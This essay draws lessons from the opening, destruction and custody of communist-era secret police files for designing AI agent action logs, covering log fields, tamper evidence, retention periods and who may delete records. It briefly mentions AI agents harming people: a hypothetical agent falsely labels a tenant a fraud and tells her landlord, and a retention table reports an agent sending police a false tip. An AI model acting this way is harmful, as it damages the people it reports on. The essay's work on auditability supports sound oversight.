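# Lessons from Opening Secret Police Files for Designing AI Action Records

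## What were the secret police files, and what is an AI action record?

The communist states of central and eastern Europe had secret police who watched the population and kept files on what they learned. As communist rule collapsed from 1989 onwards, the new governments inherited these files and had to decide whether to keep them, who should hold them, who could read them, and what readers could do with the contents.

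Companies and public offices that use AI agents now face the same decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending e-mail, querying databases or making purchases. Its action record is the log of what someone asked it to do, what it read, what it did, with whose permission and with what result. Like the police files, this record contains information about people who never chose to be in it, and someone may want to read it years later for reasons nobody foresaw.

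### The Stasi and its files

Germany gave the public broader access to secret police files than any state had before, according to *The Lives of Others* (2012), Jedlitschka's survey of the records of East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi. East Germany set up the ministry in 1950 on the Soviet model to spy abroad and police the population at home, as Soutschek recounts in *From scraps of paper to mountains of files* (2025). The ministry also investigated crimes, with powers close to a public prosecutor's. It took orders from the leadership of the ruling party, the SED, and reported to it on the state of the country, bypassing the government's ministers.

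The Stasi grew from about 2,700 full-time staff in 1950 to about 91,000 by October 1989, according to *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), teaching material from Germany's Federal Archives (Bundesarchiv). Perhaps a third of them worked in administration, the archives or the medical service rather than doing secret police work. Jedlitschka estimates that there was one Stasi employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one KGB employee for every 595 in the Soviet Union.

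The Stasi also had informers, people who agreed to supply it with information and whom German law calls "unofficial collaborators". The Bundesarchiv counts about 180,000 of them in 1989, down from more than 200,000 in the mid-1970s. Older official pages, including one in the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, give 189,000. The Stasi left nearly complete statistics on its staff but only scattered ones on informers, so historians have to estimate the totals, and a difference of a few thousand means little.

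The surviving Stasi paper records fill about 112.5 kilometres of shelving and include 47.8 million index cards, according to the Bundesarchiv (2025). (Older pages give 111 kilometres and about 40 million cards.) About 51 kilometres were in the Stasi's own archive, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Tasks and Structure*. The other 61 kilometres were in the offices of the working units, much of it in disorder, when citizens occupied the buildings in the winter of 1989–90.

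**Card indexes.** People used card indexes to find all the other records. A central registry, Department XII, registered people and files, and the Stasi Records Archive's *About the archives* names the three main indexes: F 16 for real names, F 22 for procedures (the files that officers had opened), and F 77 for aliases. Someone with an informer's report signed with a cover name needed the cards to find out who had written it. Archivists still consult the cards in every search for a person.

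The central card file on individuals covers six million people, about a million of them West Germans. Having a card proves very little about a person. According to Jedlitschka, some people have one because of a routine security check, some because the Stasi tried to recruit them, and others because it put them under surveillance or helped send them to prison.

The fullest files on targets grew out of what the Stasi called an operative procedure. It usually began with a hint that someone had broken East German law. Officers then investigated the suspect and asked about their family, friends and colleagues, according to the Stasi-Mediathek's description of the Stasi's 1976 guideline. After that they drew up a plan of measures, which could include *Zersetzung*, covert interference in a person's life meant to unsettle and demoralise them. Some personal files run to a few pages and others to more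 than a hundred volumes.

A file on one suspect also contains a good deal of information about people who were never suspected. German law distinguishes the person concerned, about whom the Stasi deliberately gathered information, from the third party, who appears only because of a connection with someone else. This distinction determines what archivists black out for each reader.

**Files on informers** began before the informers knew about them. An officer who needed information from a workplace or social circle described the kind of person who could supply it, looked discreetly for candidates, and opened a preliminary file on the most likely one. The officer arranged a meeting only after a secret check of the candidate's views, career and family, and generally waited until the second or third meeting to say whom he worked for. Recruitment normally ended with the candidate handwriting and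 signing a pledge that included a cover name of the candidate's choice. The file then filled up with reports, which the informer handed over at meetings every few weeks.

The Bundesarchiv reproduces a pledge that a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl signed in March 1981. Her mother had gone to prison for applying to leave the country, and the authorities had put the girl in a children's home at nine and cut her off from her family. Officers took an interest in her after a leaflet in Madrid named her as someone East Germany was holding against her will. They met her with the headmaster's help, found her loyal, and recruited her. As a student she passed on information about other people. Her informer's file also documents what the state did to her.

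The word "informer" also covers several kinds of work. About 71 per cent of informers had the general task of watching a workplace or some other area. Another 19 per cent dealt with logistics and secrecy, and only 3 per cent worked directly against people whom the Stasi suspected of hostile activity. The Stasi marked these differences with short codes. Each code is a role label, the field that gives the capacity in which a person appears in a record. A reader who does not know the codes will misjudge people.

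**Computer data.** In 1967 Erich Mielke, the minister, announced plans for modern computers. The Stasi bought Siemens machines and later turned to East German ones, but computers never replaced its index cards. Local offices rarely used computers even in 1989, according to *Section 10*, the Museum in der Runden Ecke's guide to the former Stasi headquarters in Leipzig. These offices also filmed informers' reports and stored the copies in waterproof containers so that they could revive the whole informer network after a catastrophe.

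Most of the tapes and disks are gone because East Germany's Council of Ministers ordered their destruction in February 1990. Activists saved about 20,000 storage devices. The surviving data includes SIRA, a set of databases in which the foreign intelligence branch logged essentially all the information it obtained worldwide, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. Archivists could not use SIRA until 1998, when they worked out its data structure and could then list every document that a given spy had delivered. SIRA resembles a modern software log more closely than anything else the Stasi left behind.

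The paper records posed the same problem in a milder form. Jedlitschka notes that the Stasi left the archivists no organisation charts or instructions for its card systems, and that the archivists needed years to reconstruct both.

### The sister services

The other states of the Soviet bloc had similar secret police services, and they opened the files at very different speeds. Hungary is still opening its files. The Star's *Hungary's next government vows to open communist-era secret police archives* (2026) reported in April that people could see their own files but that the state, unlike Poland or the Czech Republic, had never officially named collaborators. The new government then announced a bill to release the first data on 22 October and recruitment dossiers by the end of the year, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary to release some communist era secret service files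 on Oct 22*. The German dates below come from the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Fact-Sheet*. Most of the other dates are the years of the statutes.

| Country | Service | How access came about |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Stasi | Stasi Records Act, December 1991; first citizens read their files, January 1992; Federal Archives take over, June 2021 |
| Czechoslovakia and successors | State Security (StB) | Federal vetting law, 1991; Czech law on access to one's own file, 1996; Slovak law, 2002 |
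| Poland | Security Service (SB) | Law creating the Institute of National Remembrance, 1998 |
| Hungary | State security departments of the Interior Ministry | Historical Office, 1997; Historical Archives, 2003; plan to publish card and tape data, 2026 |
| Romania | Securitate | Law 187 on access to one's own file, 1999 |
| Bulgaria | State Security (DS) | First access law, 1997; law creating a files commission, 2006 |
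| Latvia | KGB of the Latvian Soviet Republic | Law on the remaining KGB documents, 1994; informer cards go online, December 2018 |

### An AI action record, field by field

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of what an action record should contain, in a companion volume to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The third of the volume's ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents is auditability, which requires an agent's decisions and actions to stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", both while it works and afterwards. Whoever builds the agent should build the logging. The operator, the organisation that puts the agent to work, should adapt the logging to its own setting and protect the logs.

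To illustrate the fields, suppose a city housing office's AI agent reads a repair request from Anna, a tenant. It also reads a noise complaint from her neighbour, Ben, and a note about her sister's illness. It marks Anna as "possible fraud" and e-mails her landlord. Clara, a caseworker, has approved this with one click.

| Field | What it holds | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What set the agent to work | Anna's repair request |
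| Permission | Which agent acted, for whom, and within what limits | The office's agent, acting for the office |
| Data read | What the agent opened, and what it found there | Anna's request, Ben's complaint, the note on the sister |
| Tool call and arguments | The operation the agent triggered, with the exact values it supplied | Set a label: Anna, "possible fraud". Send an e-mail: the landlord's address, the text |
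| Result | What came back, and what changed | Anna now carries the label; the landlord has the e-mail |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model wrote while working towards the action, where the operator stores it | Whatever the model wrote between reading about Anna and labelling her |
| Human approval | Who agreed, to what, and when | Clara's click |

A language model only produces text. To do anything else, it writes a tool call, a short structured instruction that names an operation and supplies the values for it, called arguments. Ordinary software around the model then carries out the instruction. Developers often leave the arguments out of their logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that queries a database. The log records the query but neither its arguments nor the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. If the housing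 office kept its log that way, an investigator would see that the agent had opened some files before it labelled Anna, but would not find Ben's complaint or the sister's illness in the log.

Permission is harder to record than it looks. Bengio and colleagues want every agent to have its own verifiable identity, with credentials limited in scope and time. They cite a growing view among standards bodies and researchers that an agent should act openly on a user's behalf and never pass as the user. If the housing office's agent worked under Clara's login, the record would show Clara reading a medical note about a tenant's sister, and she might have to answer for that years later.

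The reasoning trace is the field with the least precedent in ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues want it to cover how the agent split up its task, which plans it rejected, and how the material it retrieved influenced its decisions. In Anna's case, only the trace might show whether the illness had anything to do with the fraud label. In guidance they cite, Google asks for intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible, so an investigator cannot count on finding any.

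Clara's click raises a different problem, because one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an e-mail, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. A log that holds only the final e-mail makes it look as if nothing went wrong. They also note that an auditor checking a rule against a record can reach three conclusions: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. An auditor can easily check the rule "A caseworker must approve every fraud label" if the record has an approval field, but cannot check "A caseworker must look at the evidence first" if the record keeps only the time of a click.

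All of this assumes that nobody has altered the record since. Tamper evidence lets a reader detect later changes, and Nian and colleagues grade it in four levels. The lowest is a log that anyone with access can edit unnoticed. The second accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. The third ties each entry to the one before with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, so that changing one entry breaks the links after it. The highest uses digital signatures, which outsiders can check without trusting the operator. Speed is a poor reason to omit tamper evidence, since checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their tests.

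The seven fields describe a good record, but many real records fall well short of that standard. Nian and colleagues judge that, for most agent systems now in use, nobody could confidently say what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Pressure to record more is growing, though. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime.

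### Why the two can be compared

The comparison is an inference from similarities in how the two kinds of record are structured. Those similarities do not depend on anyone's motives. A housing office is not a secret police force, and its agent did not set out to harm Anna.

The most obvious similarity is that people appear in the record in different roles. Anna is there because the agent was dealing with her, and her sister only because they are related. Clara is the official who gave approval, and the landlord received a damaging message. Archivists in Berlin have been sorting people into roles of this kind since 1992. Ben's role is easy to misread. Because he supplied information, a careless reader might think he accused Anna of fraud, when he only complained about noise to the office that handles it and agreed to nothing else. Without a label recording that role, he could have trouble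 proving this in ten years.

Stasi officers wrote their files for other officers and the party leadership. By 2020 the archive had received more than 7.3 million applications and requests from citizens who wanted to see their own files and from employers, pension offices, courts, researchers and journalists. The people who design AI action records mostly have engineers and auditors in mind. Bengio and colleagues add the end user, who should be able to inspect what the agent did on their behalf. In the housing office, the agent acted on behalf of the office. Anna is an affected party, someone outside the developer and the operator who was affected by the action, and a screen built for the end user would not help her.

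Both kinds of record also raise the question of how to search them. According to the Bundesarchiv, archivists can search 97.6 per cent of the paper in the Stasi archive by a person's name, but only about 40 per cent by subject. Searching by name helps people find their own files, and it once helped the officers who built the card indexes look up other people. If an operator makes its action records searchable by name, Anna will be able to find every entry about herself, but any employee with access will be able to find those entries too.

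The most important similarity for design is that the details that make a record useful also make it dangerous. An investigator needs the contents of Ben's complaint and the note on Anna's sister to establish what happened to Anna, but those entries expose Ben and the sister. Google's guidance warns that logs become a target for attackers because they contain what users typed and what the agent passed to its tools. Nian and colleagues deliberately leave privacy out of their five conditions for an auditable system and class it as a constraint on how operators may collect, keep or redact the evidence. That is a reasonable way to define auditability, but the constraint still has to be worked out. The secret police archives have worked under a similar one for more than thirty years.

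## Should the records be kept or destroyed?

In the autumn of 1989, Stasi officers began destroying their own files. According to the Bundesarchiv's *The Reconstruction of Torn Documents*, they had orders to remove traces of unlawful acts and anything that identified people, and they also destroyed a lot of everyday paperwork. They shredded, pulped and burned what they could. They tore up a great deal more by hand and put it in sacks to destroy later.

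Citizens interrupted the destruction of the files. On 4 December 1989, people in Erfurt occupied the Stasi's district office, and crowds in other cities soon did the same. Danielson (2004) recounts in *Privacy Rights and the Rights of Political Victims* that loyal staff at the Berlin headquarters ran the shredders around the clock until citizens entered on 15 January 1990. The people who went in wanted proof of what the regime had done. They also wanted to know who had been reporting on them, since some had lost their jobs or their freedom because of those reports.

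### The case for destroying everything

The commission that was winding up the Stasi then proposed to destroy all the records the crowds had just saved. It argued that the files were full of damaging personal information that West Germany's intelligence service and its allies would want. Closing the files might not keep them out, so only destruction would protect the privacy of the people in the files.

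The fear was well founded, because the CIA did get hold of large sets of Stasi records in those months. But the commission was a poor judge of the matter because, in Danielson's account, it also served the interests of the old regime, which had misdeeds to hide. Others wanted the files gone for different reasons. East Germany's elected prime minister predicted murder and manslaughter if anyone opened them, and people in east and west doubted that the country could cope with so much of its past at once.

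For a while the advocates of destruction got their way. The Round Table, a forum where the old parties and the opposition negotiated, backed the destruction of the Stasi's computer data that February, though somebody secretly copied part of it onto diskettes first. The Round Table and the interim government also allowed the destruction of the foreign intelligence branch's paper records. The Bundesarchiv still defends the decision to destroy the passport control department's card indexes of people's journeys in and out of the country, on the grounds that it was in line with ordinary data protection rules.

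Opinion changed in March 1990, when rumours about collaborators began to circulate. A political opponent accused the dissident Ralf Hirsch of having Stasi connections. Hirsch got to see his file with great difficulty, and found the words "very uncooperative" stamped in it. He told the New York Times that he would have been finished without the file. An anonymous caller offered to sell another dissident, Bärbel Bohley, her own file. Shortly before the election of 18 March, records showed that Wolfgang Schnur, a leading conservative candidate, had worked for the Stasi for many years.

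These cases weakened the argument for destruction. Hirsch needed his file to clear his name, and voters needed a file to learn about Schnur. Bohley's caller apparently already had a file, so burning the official files would only have made private ones more valuable.

In August 1990 the East German parliament voted to open the files to victims. When the draft treaty on German unification left this out, activists occupied part of the headquarters again, some of them on hunger strike, until the negotiators put it back. The winning side accepted that the files were dangerous and answered the privacy argument by restricting access, so that victims could read their own files but not other people's.

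Danielson concludes that the dire predictions were wrong and that opening the files did good. But Danielson is an archivist, the article openly favours opening the files, and we can't observe what would have happened if Germany had burned them. Greece is the closest comparison.

### Greece burned its files

Greek police began keeping files on citizens' political opinions in the 1920s. At first the files were mainly on communists, but later they covered almost anyone who opposed the government. From the civil war of 1946–49 onwards, people needed a certificate of loyalty to get a public job, a passport or even a driving licence. By 1989 police stations held an estimated 17 million files in a country of just over ten million people, according to *Renegotiations of Twentieth-Century History*, a 2013 article on Greek archives. Many files were about people who had died, some people had files in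 several places, and nobody had ever catalogued the files.

On 29 August 1989 a Greek coalition government of conservatives and the radical left had nearly all of the police files on citizens burned. Police trucks took files to a steelworks. A Public Order Ministry official called the burning "a necessary prerequisite for national conciliation" (The Press, *Greece burns files on citizens*, 1989). Historians objected that it broke the law on public archives, and proposed keeping the files closed for as long as necessary. Much of the public doubted that any government would leave the files alone. The socialist party, PASOK, protested loudest, although its own government had decided to burn the files five years earlier and backed out at the last minute.

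More than twenty years after the fire, many Greeks still believed that someone had hidden copies of the files and might use them again. The government had in fact kept about 2,000 files on well-known people and never explained how it chose them. Researchers cannot see these files or even the catalogue. The government closed them for twenty years, then announced that they would stay closed for another twenty.

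Most Greeks also lost any chance to learn what the state knew about them. Leonidas Kallivretakis, a historian who had been a student activist against the dictatorship of 1967–74, asked for his file in October 1981. He saw part of it briefly, in a minister's office with a police escort. Others who asked got no more access than he did, and after 1989 almost no files were left.

Alessio Giussani, writing in Eurozine in 2023, goes further and argues that "reconciliation by decree" left the habit of surveillance intact in the Greek state. He connects it to a wiretapping scandal that broke in 2022. That connection is hard to establish. Giussani himself notes that much of the dictatorship's bureaucracy stayed in place after 1974 and that an industry now sells spyware to governments. Poland, which kept its secret police files, also had a spyware scandal.

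### What partial destruction costs

The Stasi left about 16,000 sacks and other containers of hand-torn paper, which the Bundesarchiv estimates hold 40 to 55 million pages. The machine-shredded paper no longer exists. The Stasi files agency inspected and discarded a few thousand more bags in 1991 because the pieces were too small to reassemble.

The Bundesregierung's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), the federal government's report to parliament, states that by January 2026 archivists had rebuilt about 1.74 million sheets from some 600 containers by hand, and software had pieced together another 91,000 pages from 23 containers. Most of that work is old. Between July 2023 and June 2025 archivists rebuilt only about 23,000 sheets by hand, according to the Bundesarchiv, or about eight containers at the average so far of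 2,900 sheets per container. The headline of MOZ's *Stasi-Unterlagen* (2026), a September article by Christian Booß, gives a similar pace of 22 sacks in five years. At that pace, the remaining containers would take about 3,500 years.

From 2007 the applied research organisation Fraunhofer received about 6.5 million euros to develop software to speed this up. The program could match fragments, but it never reached the target of rebuilding 80 per cent automatically, and the scanners could not handle the quantity. Work stopped in 2016. The Bundesarchiv has since proposed a new trial costing three million euros, and the full job could cost tens or hundreds of millions. The government has not budgeted money even for the trial.

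The rebuilt pages have been worth the effort. They helped people establish what had happened to them and obtain rehabilitation. They also document the persecution of dissidents such as Robert Havemann and include extensive files on an informer with the cover name "Schäfer", who worked among dissidents in the 1980s. When parliament made reconstruction a legal duty in 2021, it hoped that victims would receive such papers in their lifetimes, but few will at the present pace.

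Hungary has larger gaps. Its secret police used an estimated 150,000 informers over four decades, and records survive for only about a third of them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary opens communist-era informer files* (2026). Many files were probably destroyed in the 1956 uprising. Others disappeared during the transition to democracy, and some may be in Moscow.

The computer records have gaps too. The Hungarian services began storing data on magnetic tape in the 1970s, and someone later deleted part of it. The tapes once covered 150,000 to 160,000 people, but specialists could recover data on only about 55,000, according to RTL.hu's *1,1 millióan kerestek rá az ügynöklistákra* (2026). These numbers may resemble the informer figures only by coincidence, because the tapes also listed people the informers had watched.

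Unlike complete destruction, partial destruction is unfair to the informers whose records survive. They now appear in a public database, while perhaps two out of three informers do not, because their records were lost in an uprising or burned by an official. People who are falsely accused are even worse off. Hirsch could point to the stamp on his papers, but in Hungary a missing name may mean either that the person never informed or that the file is gone.

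### How long AI logs last now

Operators of AI agents usually delete logs on a schedule. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends keeping debug logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. How long a record lasts therefore depends on its category. If the housing office classified its agent's reasoning trace as a debug log, the only text that might explain why the agent marked Anna as "possible fraud" could be deleted within two weeks, while the label stayed on her file for years.

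AWS also advises operators to remove personal data before storing a log, arguing that everyone who later reads that data creates a data protection problem. This would protect Ben and Anna's sister, but an investigator could not see what the agent had read about them.

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum for high-risk systems, which include those that help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Three of its provisions matter here:

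- **Article 12** contains the automatic logging requirement mentioned earlier. The logs must include events that help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, which is roughly what this subject calls the developer, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- **Article 26(6)** places the same duty on the deployer, the Act's word for the operator.

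Both retention duties apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 18 of the Act is much stricter about technical documentation, which a provider must keep for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in year nine could therefore read how the developer designed the agent but might find no record of what it did.

The logging duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, partly because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). The new dates cover most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the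 Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and all three logging articles are in that chapter.

Data protection law generally favours deletion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can ask for erasure. Exceptions apply where a law requires the data to be kept or where someone needs it for a legal claim. Article 18 also lets people ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for a legal claim. Anna could ask the housing office to keep the record on this basis, if she knew that it existed.

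A court can block deletion. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright, and they argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall might delete the evidence. OpenAI normally removed a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, but now it had to keep such chats, even where privacy law might have required their deletion.

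The order covered users of the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and companies that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions or customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. A district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold what it had already preserved. The dispute led OpenAI to keep deleted chats for four and a half months, though most of the people who had deleted them had no part in it.

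### Retention and the time it takes to discover a harm

A record survives only if somebody discovers the harm and gets the operator to stop deletion within the retention period. That period starts when the agent acts, which may be long before anyone suffers from the action.

The table sets three retention periods against some delays. The two involving Anna are invented and the others are real.

| What comes to light | D | R = 30 days | R = six months | R = ten years |
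|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's landlord confronts her with the agent's e-mail | 1 week | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Anthropic finds that its AI agent sent police a false tip (2026) | About 2 months | Gone | Kept | Kept |
| A second landlord turns Anna down because of the fraud label | 14 months | Gone | Gone | Kept |
| Kallivretakis asks for his file from the dictatorship (1981) | 7 to 14 years | Gone | Gone | Partly kept |
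| Stasi files open to the people in them (1992), including a pledge from March 1981 | Almost 11 years | Gone | Gone | Gone |

The sixteen-year-old from the children's home signed the pledge in the last row. A ten-year rule would have removed it from her file in March 1991, nine months before Germany passed the law that opened the archive.

Real delays vary, so it is more useful to estimate the share of harms a rule would cover. Suppose that half of all harms come to light within some period m, half of the remainder within the next m, and so on. If records are kept for a period R, evidence survives for a share 1 − 2^(−R/m) of harms. If m is six months, a 30-day rule covers 11 per cent of harms, a six-month rule 50 per cent and a ten-year rule nearly all of them. If m is two years, the figures are 3, 16 and 97 per cent. The steady halving is a simplification, but any long delay will reduce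 the coverage of short rules in much the same way.

Legal deadlines are a reason to take the longer delays seriously. The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It generally allows claims for ten years after a product goes on the market. An operator may lawfully delete a log in the first year that someone needs for a valid claim in the third.

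But keeping everything for ten years would be a bad answer. At a steady volume, ten years of logs hold twenty times as much as six months of logs, and a thief or a curious employee could look up Ben and Anna's sister in all of it. Operators can also meet the condition by making D smaller. If the housing office told Anna about the fraud label on the day the agent applied it, six months might be enough.

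### Who may delete, and what should remain

These cases suggest some rules for operators. They are inferences, since no archive has tried them on AI logs.

**Nobody should be able to delete the record of their own conduct.** Stasi officers did this in 1989, and the commission that followed wanted to destroy the rest. A custodian with no misdeeds to hide can also have a motive to destroy records. Jungle World, a German weekly, reported that the Stasi files agency was under pressure to catalogue its holdings quickly or lose its independence early, and each record it threw away raised the percentage it had catalogued. A long-serving employee complained anonymously that the agency was discarding papers it would need to make sense of the reconstructed ones. One anonymous employee's complaint is weak evidence, but the incentive follows from how the percentage is calculated.

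The safest way to delete AI action records is on a schedule that the operator sets in advance and software carries out. Anyone who wants to delete records early or shorten the schedule should need approval from outside the team that runs the agent. Clara and her managers should not be able to shorten it after Anna has complained. The schedule should also depend on how the action affects people. The record of an agent's failed attempt to open a calendar can be deleted after a month. The office should keep the evidence for a fraud label, including any reasoning trace it stored, for at least as long as the label can do damage.

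**A complaint should suspend deletion of the relevant records.** Lawyers call an instruction to do this a legal hold. Affected parties should be able to trigger one themselves, because they lose most if the record disappears. The hold should be narrow. The OpenAI order covered almost everybody because the publishers could not say in advance which deleted chats would matter. The housing office could use a narrower hold if its logs had the fields described earlier. A hold for Anna would cover the label, the e-mail, Clara's approval and whatever the agent read beforehand, and it would leave other tenants' records on their normal deletion schedule. Copies under a hold belong in a separate store that ordinary staff cannot search. Each hold needs an end date and a named person who must give reasons for extending it.

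**Every deletion should leave a record.** The Bundesarchiv still cannot calculate how much the Stasi destroyed, and nobody outside the Greek government knows why it spared those 2,000 files. With a deletion record, people could answer such questions even though the contents were gone. The record should list the number and dates of the deleted entries, the rule or order behind the deletion, who authorised it and when it happened. This is small enough for an operator to keep for decades.

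Removing an entry from a hash-linked tamper-evident log would look like tampering. The operator can instead delete the entry's contents and keep its fingerprint, so later readers can still check the chain. The software should mix a random value into each fingerprint and delete that value along with the contents. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "Anna, possible fraud", compute its fingerprint and confirm the guess.

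Many Greeks suspected that someone had kept copies of the files. A deletion record cannot rule that out, but it can list every system and outside recipient that had a copy, so that an auditor knows where to look. In Anna's case, the list would include her landlord's inbox, which the operator's deletion schedule doesn't cover.

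## Who should hold the records?

The custodian physically holds the records and decides, under the law, who can see them. It can also break any rule about keeping them without being noticed. The post-communist states chose very different custodians. Germany set up a special authority for the Stasi files, and Poland set up an institute that also prosecutes crimes. Hungary and Romania left many files for years with the security services that had replaced the old ones.

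### Germany: an independent commissioner

Germany already had a national archive, the Bundesarchiv, which wanted to apply its usual rules to the Stasi records. According to Danielson, its plan would have closed the records for thirty years to everyone except government bodies with privileged access. Personal files would typically have stayed closed until thirty years after the person's death, a rule that, taken literally, would have prevented anyone from ever reading their own file.

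The Stasi Records Act of 1991 gave the files to a Federal Commissioner instead of the Bundesarchiv. The government nominated the commissioner, and parliament elected them for a five-year term, renewable once. The first was Joachim Gauck, a pastor from Rostock who had pressed for open files in the last East German parliament. His successors, Marianne Birthler and Roland Jahn, also came from the East German opposition.

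The *Stasi Records Act* (English edition, Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records, 2017) required the commissioner to refuse any use it did not allow and any disclosure that would harm other people's legitimate interests (Articles 3 and 4). An authority that disagreed could go to court, and a prosecutor could block the use of records for a limited time to protect a criminal case. The commissioner also had to give any classified West German government papers the Stasi had obtained to the interior minister or the relevant state authority, and could keep only a copy.

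The commissioner also had no say in what happened to the people in the files. When an employer asks about someone, the Stasi Records Archive reports any evidence of collaboration, and the employer decides what to do about it.

Critics objected to the authority employing former Stasi staff. Gauck had hired them because they knew the archive, and more than forty still worked there when Jahn took over in 2011. Jahn called this a slap in the face for the victims, and parliament changed the act that year to have them moved elsewhere. Gauck's decision is easier to defend given that the Stasi had left no instructions for its card systems. Still, people the Stasi had spied on had good reason to distrust an archive where former Stasi employees handled their files.

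In June 2021 the Bundesarchiv took over the records after all. The act's access rules still apply, but the president of an ordinary government archive, whom parliament does not elect, is now in charge. Some former dissidents and historians feared that the records would lose their independence and symbolic importance. Supporters of the merger wanted permanent storage and professional conservation. By then the rules had been in use for almost thirty years and courts had tested them, so the merger was much less risky than it would have been in 1991.

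### Poland: an archive with prosecutors

Poland's Institute of National Remembrance (IPN) holds the files, employs historians to study them, and has its own prosecutors for Nazi and communist crimes. Since 2007 it has checked the declarations that office-holders must make about past work for the secret police. The lower house of parliament elects the institute's president for a five-year term, with the consent of the upper house.

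At first the IPN itself decided who counted as a victim, and only victims had a right to see their files. It had less control over papers that the current security services wanted to keep secret. Their chiefs could have documents placed in a section of the archive closed to most researchers, until parliament abolished the section in 2016.

When prosecutors and archivists work in one institution, the prosecutors can retrieve files that somebody is hiding. But the same institution then chooses which files to study, publishes the results and brings charges. In 2008 the IPN published a book by two of its historians, who argued that Lech Wałęsa, the leader of the Solidarity trade union and later Poland's president, had been an informer in the early 1970s. Critics saw the book as a political attack by an institution whose leaders owed their posts to Wałęsa's opponents. Parliament has since changed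 how the leadership is chosen more than once. Karol Nawrocki, who headed the IPN from 2021, won Poland's presidential election in 2025 with the backing of the Law and Justice party. None of this proves that anyone at the IPN misused a file, but supporters of other parties will find it hard to trust the institution with the records when its head may later run against their candidate.

Romania went further and let its files council rule on whether someone had collaborated. In 2008 the constitutional court struck down the law behind the council, because the council was acting as a court.

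### Hungary and Romania: the successor service

Romania's new domestic intelligence service, the SRI, inherited the Securitate's archive in 1990. Parliament appoints the SRI's director on the president's proposal. In 1991 journalists dug up Securitate papers that the SRI had buried near the village of Berevoiești. The access law of 1999 created the files council, whose members parliament appointed, but left the files with the SRI. The council had to request them, and the SRI could refuse on national security grounds. The SRI handed over most of the archive only in 2005 and 2006, under pressure from the president.

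Hungary moved its secret police files out of the security services in stages. The speaker of parliament appoints the head of the Historical Archives, but for years the services, which answer to ministers, decided which old records they still needed. In 2007 the government asked a committee under the historian János Kenedi to find out what the services had kept. The committee found that they still held a great deal, including magnetic tapes. Some of the data that reached the archive was badly formatted, and the foreign intelligence files stayed closed.

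The services' argument had merit because they know which old sources are still in danger and which methods are still in use, and an archivist may not. However, a service that decides what to release about its predecessor may also be protecting its own staff, and outsiders can't tell which it is doing.

Access came latest and remained most limited where the successor service held the files. The choice of custodian may not have caused this, because politicians who wanted the files closed had good reason to leave them with a service that would keep them closed.

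### The duty to hand over records

Gauck's authority could protect only the records it had. Some Stasi papers were in ministries, some were with West German intelligence, and others were in private hands. Articles 7 to 9 of the act were meant to bring them together:

- **Article 7** requires public bodies to report any Stasi records they find, including copies, and to help the commissioner look for more. If there is enough reason to suspect that a public body has some, the commissioner may inspect its archives with its agreement. Private individuals and companies must also report what they have, but the article gives the commissioner no right to inspect their premises.
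- **Article 8** requires public bodies to hand over records on request. A body that needs them for a task the act allows may make copies. It may keep an original only if it cannot do without it in a particular case.
- **Article 9** requires private holders to hand over records and every copy, unless they can prove that the records are their own property. Even then, they must lend them to the commissioner for copying.

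The act defines records broadly, to cover films, tapes, copies and the "programs for automated data processing" that the Stasi used to evaluate its data. Including the programs was sensible, given that archivists needed until 1998 to understand the SIRA databases.

Article 8 has a stricter rule for German intelligence services. They must hand over all records on "persons concerned", the people the Stasi deliberately spied on, without keeping any part or copy. Wolfram Kempe, an activist who helped occupy the Stasi headquarters in September 1990, warned that other secret services could blackmail former informers into working for them (quoted in Danielson). The rule does not protect informers from this, because they are generally not persons concerned. Other articles limit what intelligence services may do with files on informers, but a service that lawfully holds a copy can break those limits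 more easily than one without a copy.

### Where custody failed

The act could not bind the CIA, which had obtained microfilms of the card indexes of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch in the confusion after the fall of the Berlin Wall. How it got them is still disputed. German counterintelligence officers had to travel to the United States in 1993 to read the cards and take notes. Between 2000 and 2003, the United States gave Germany 381 discs containing copies of the data on Germans. For about a decade, the CIA could identify East German spies whom the legal custodian of the Stasi's records could not.

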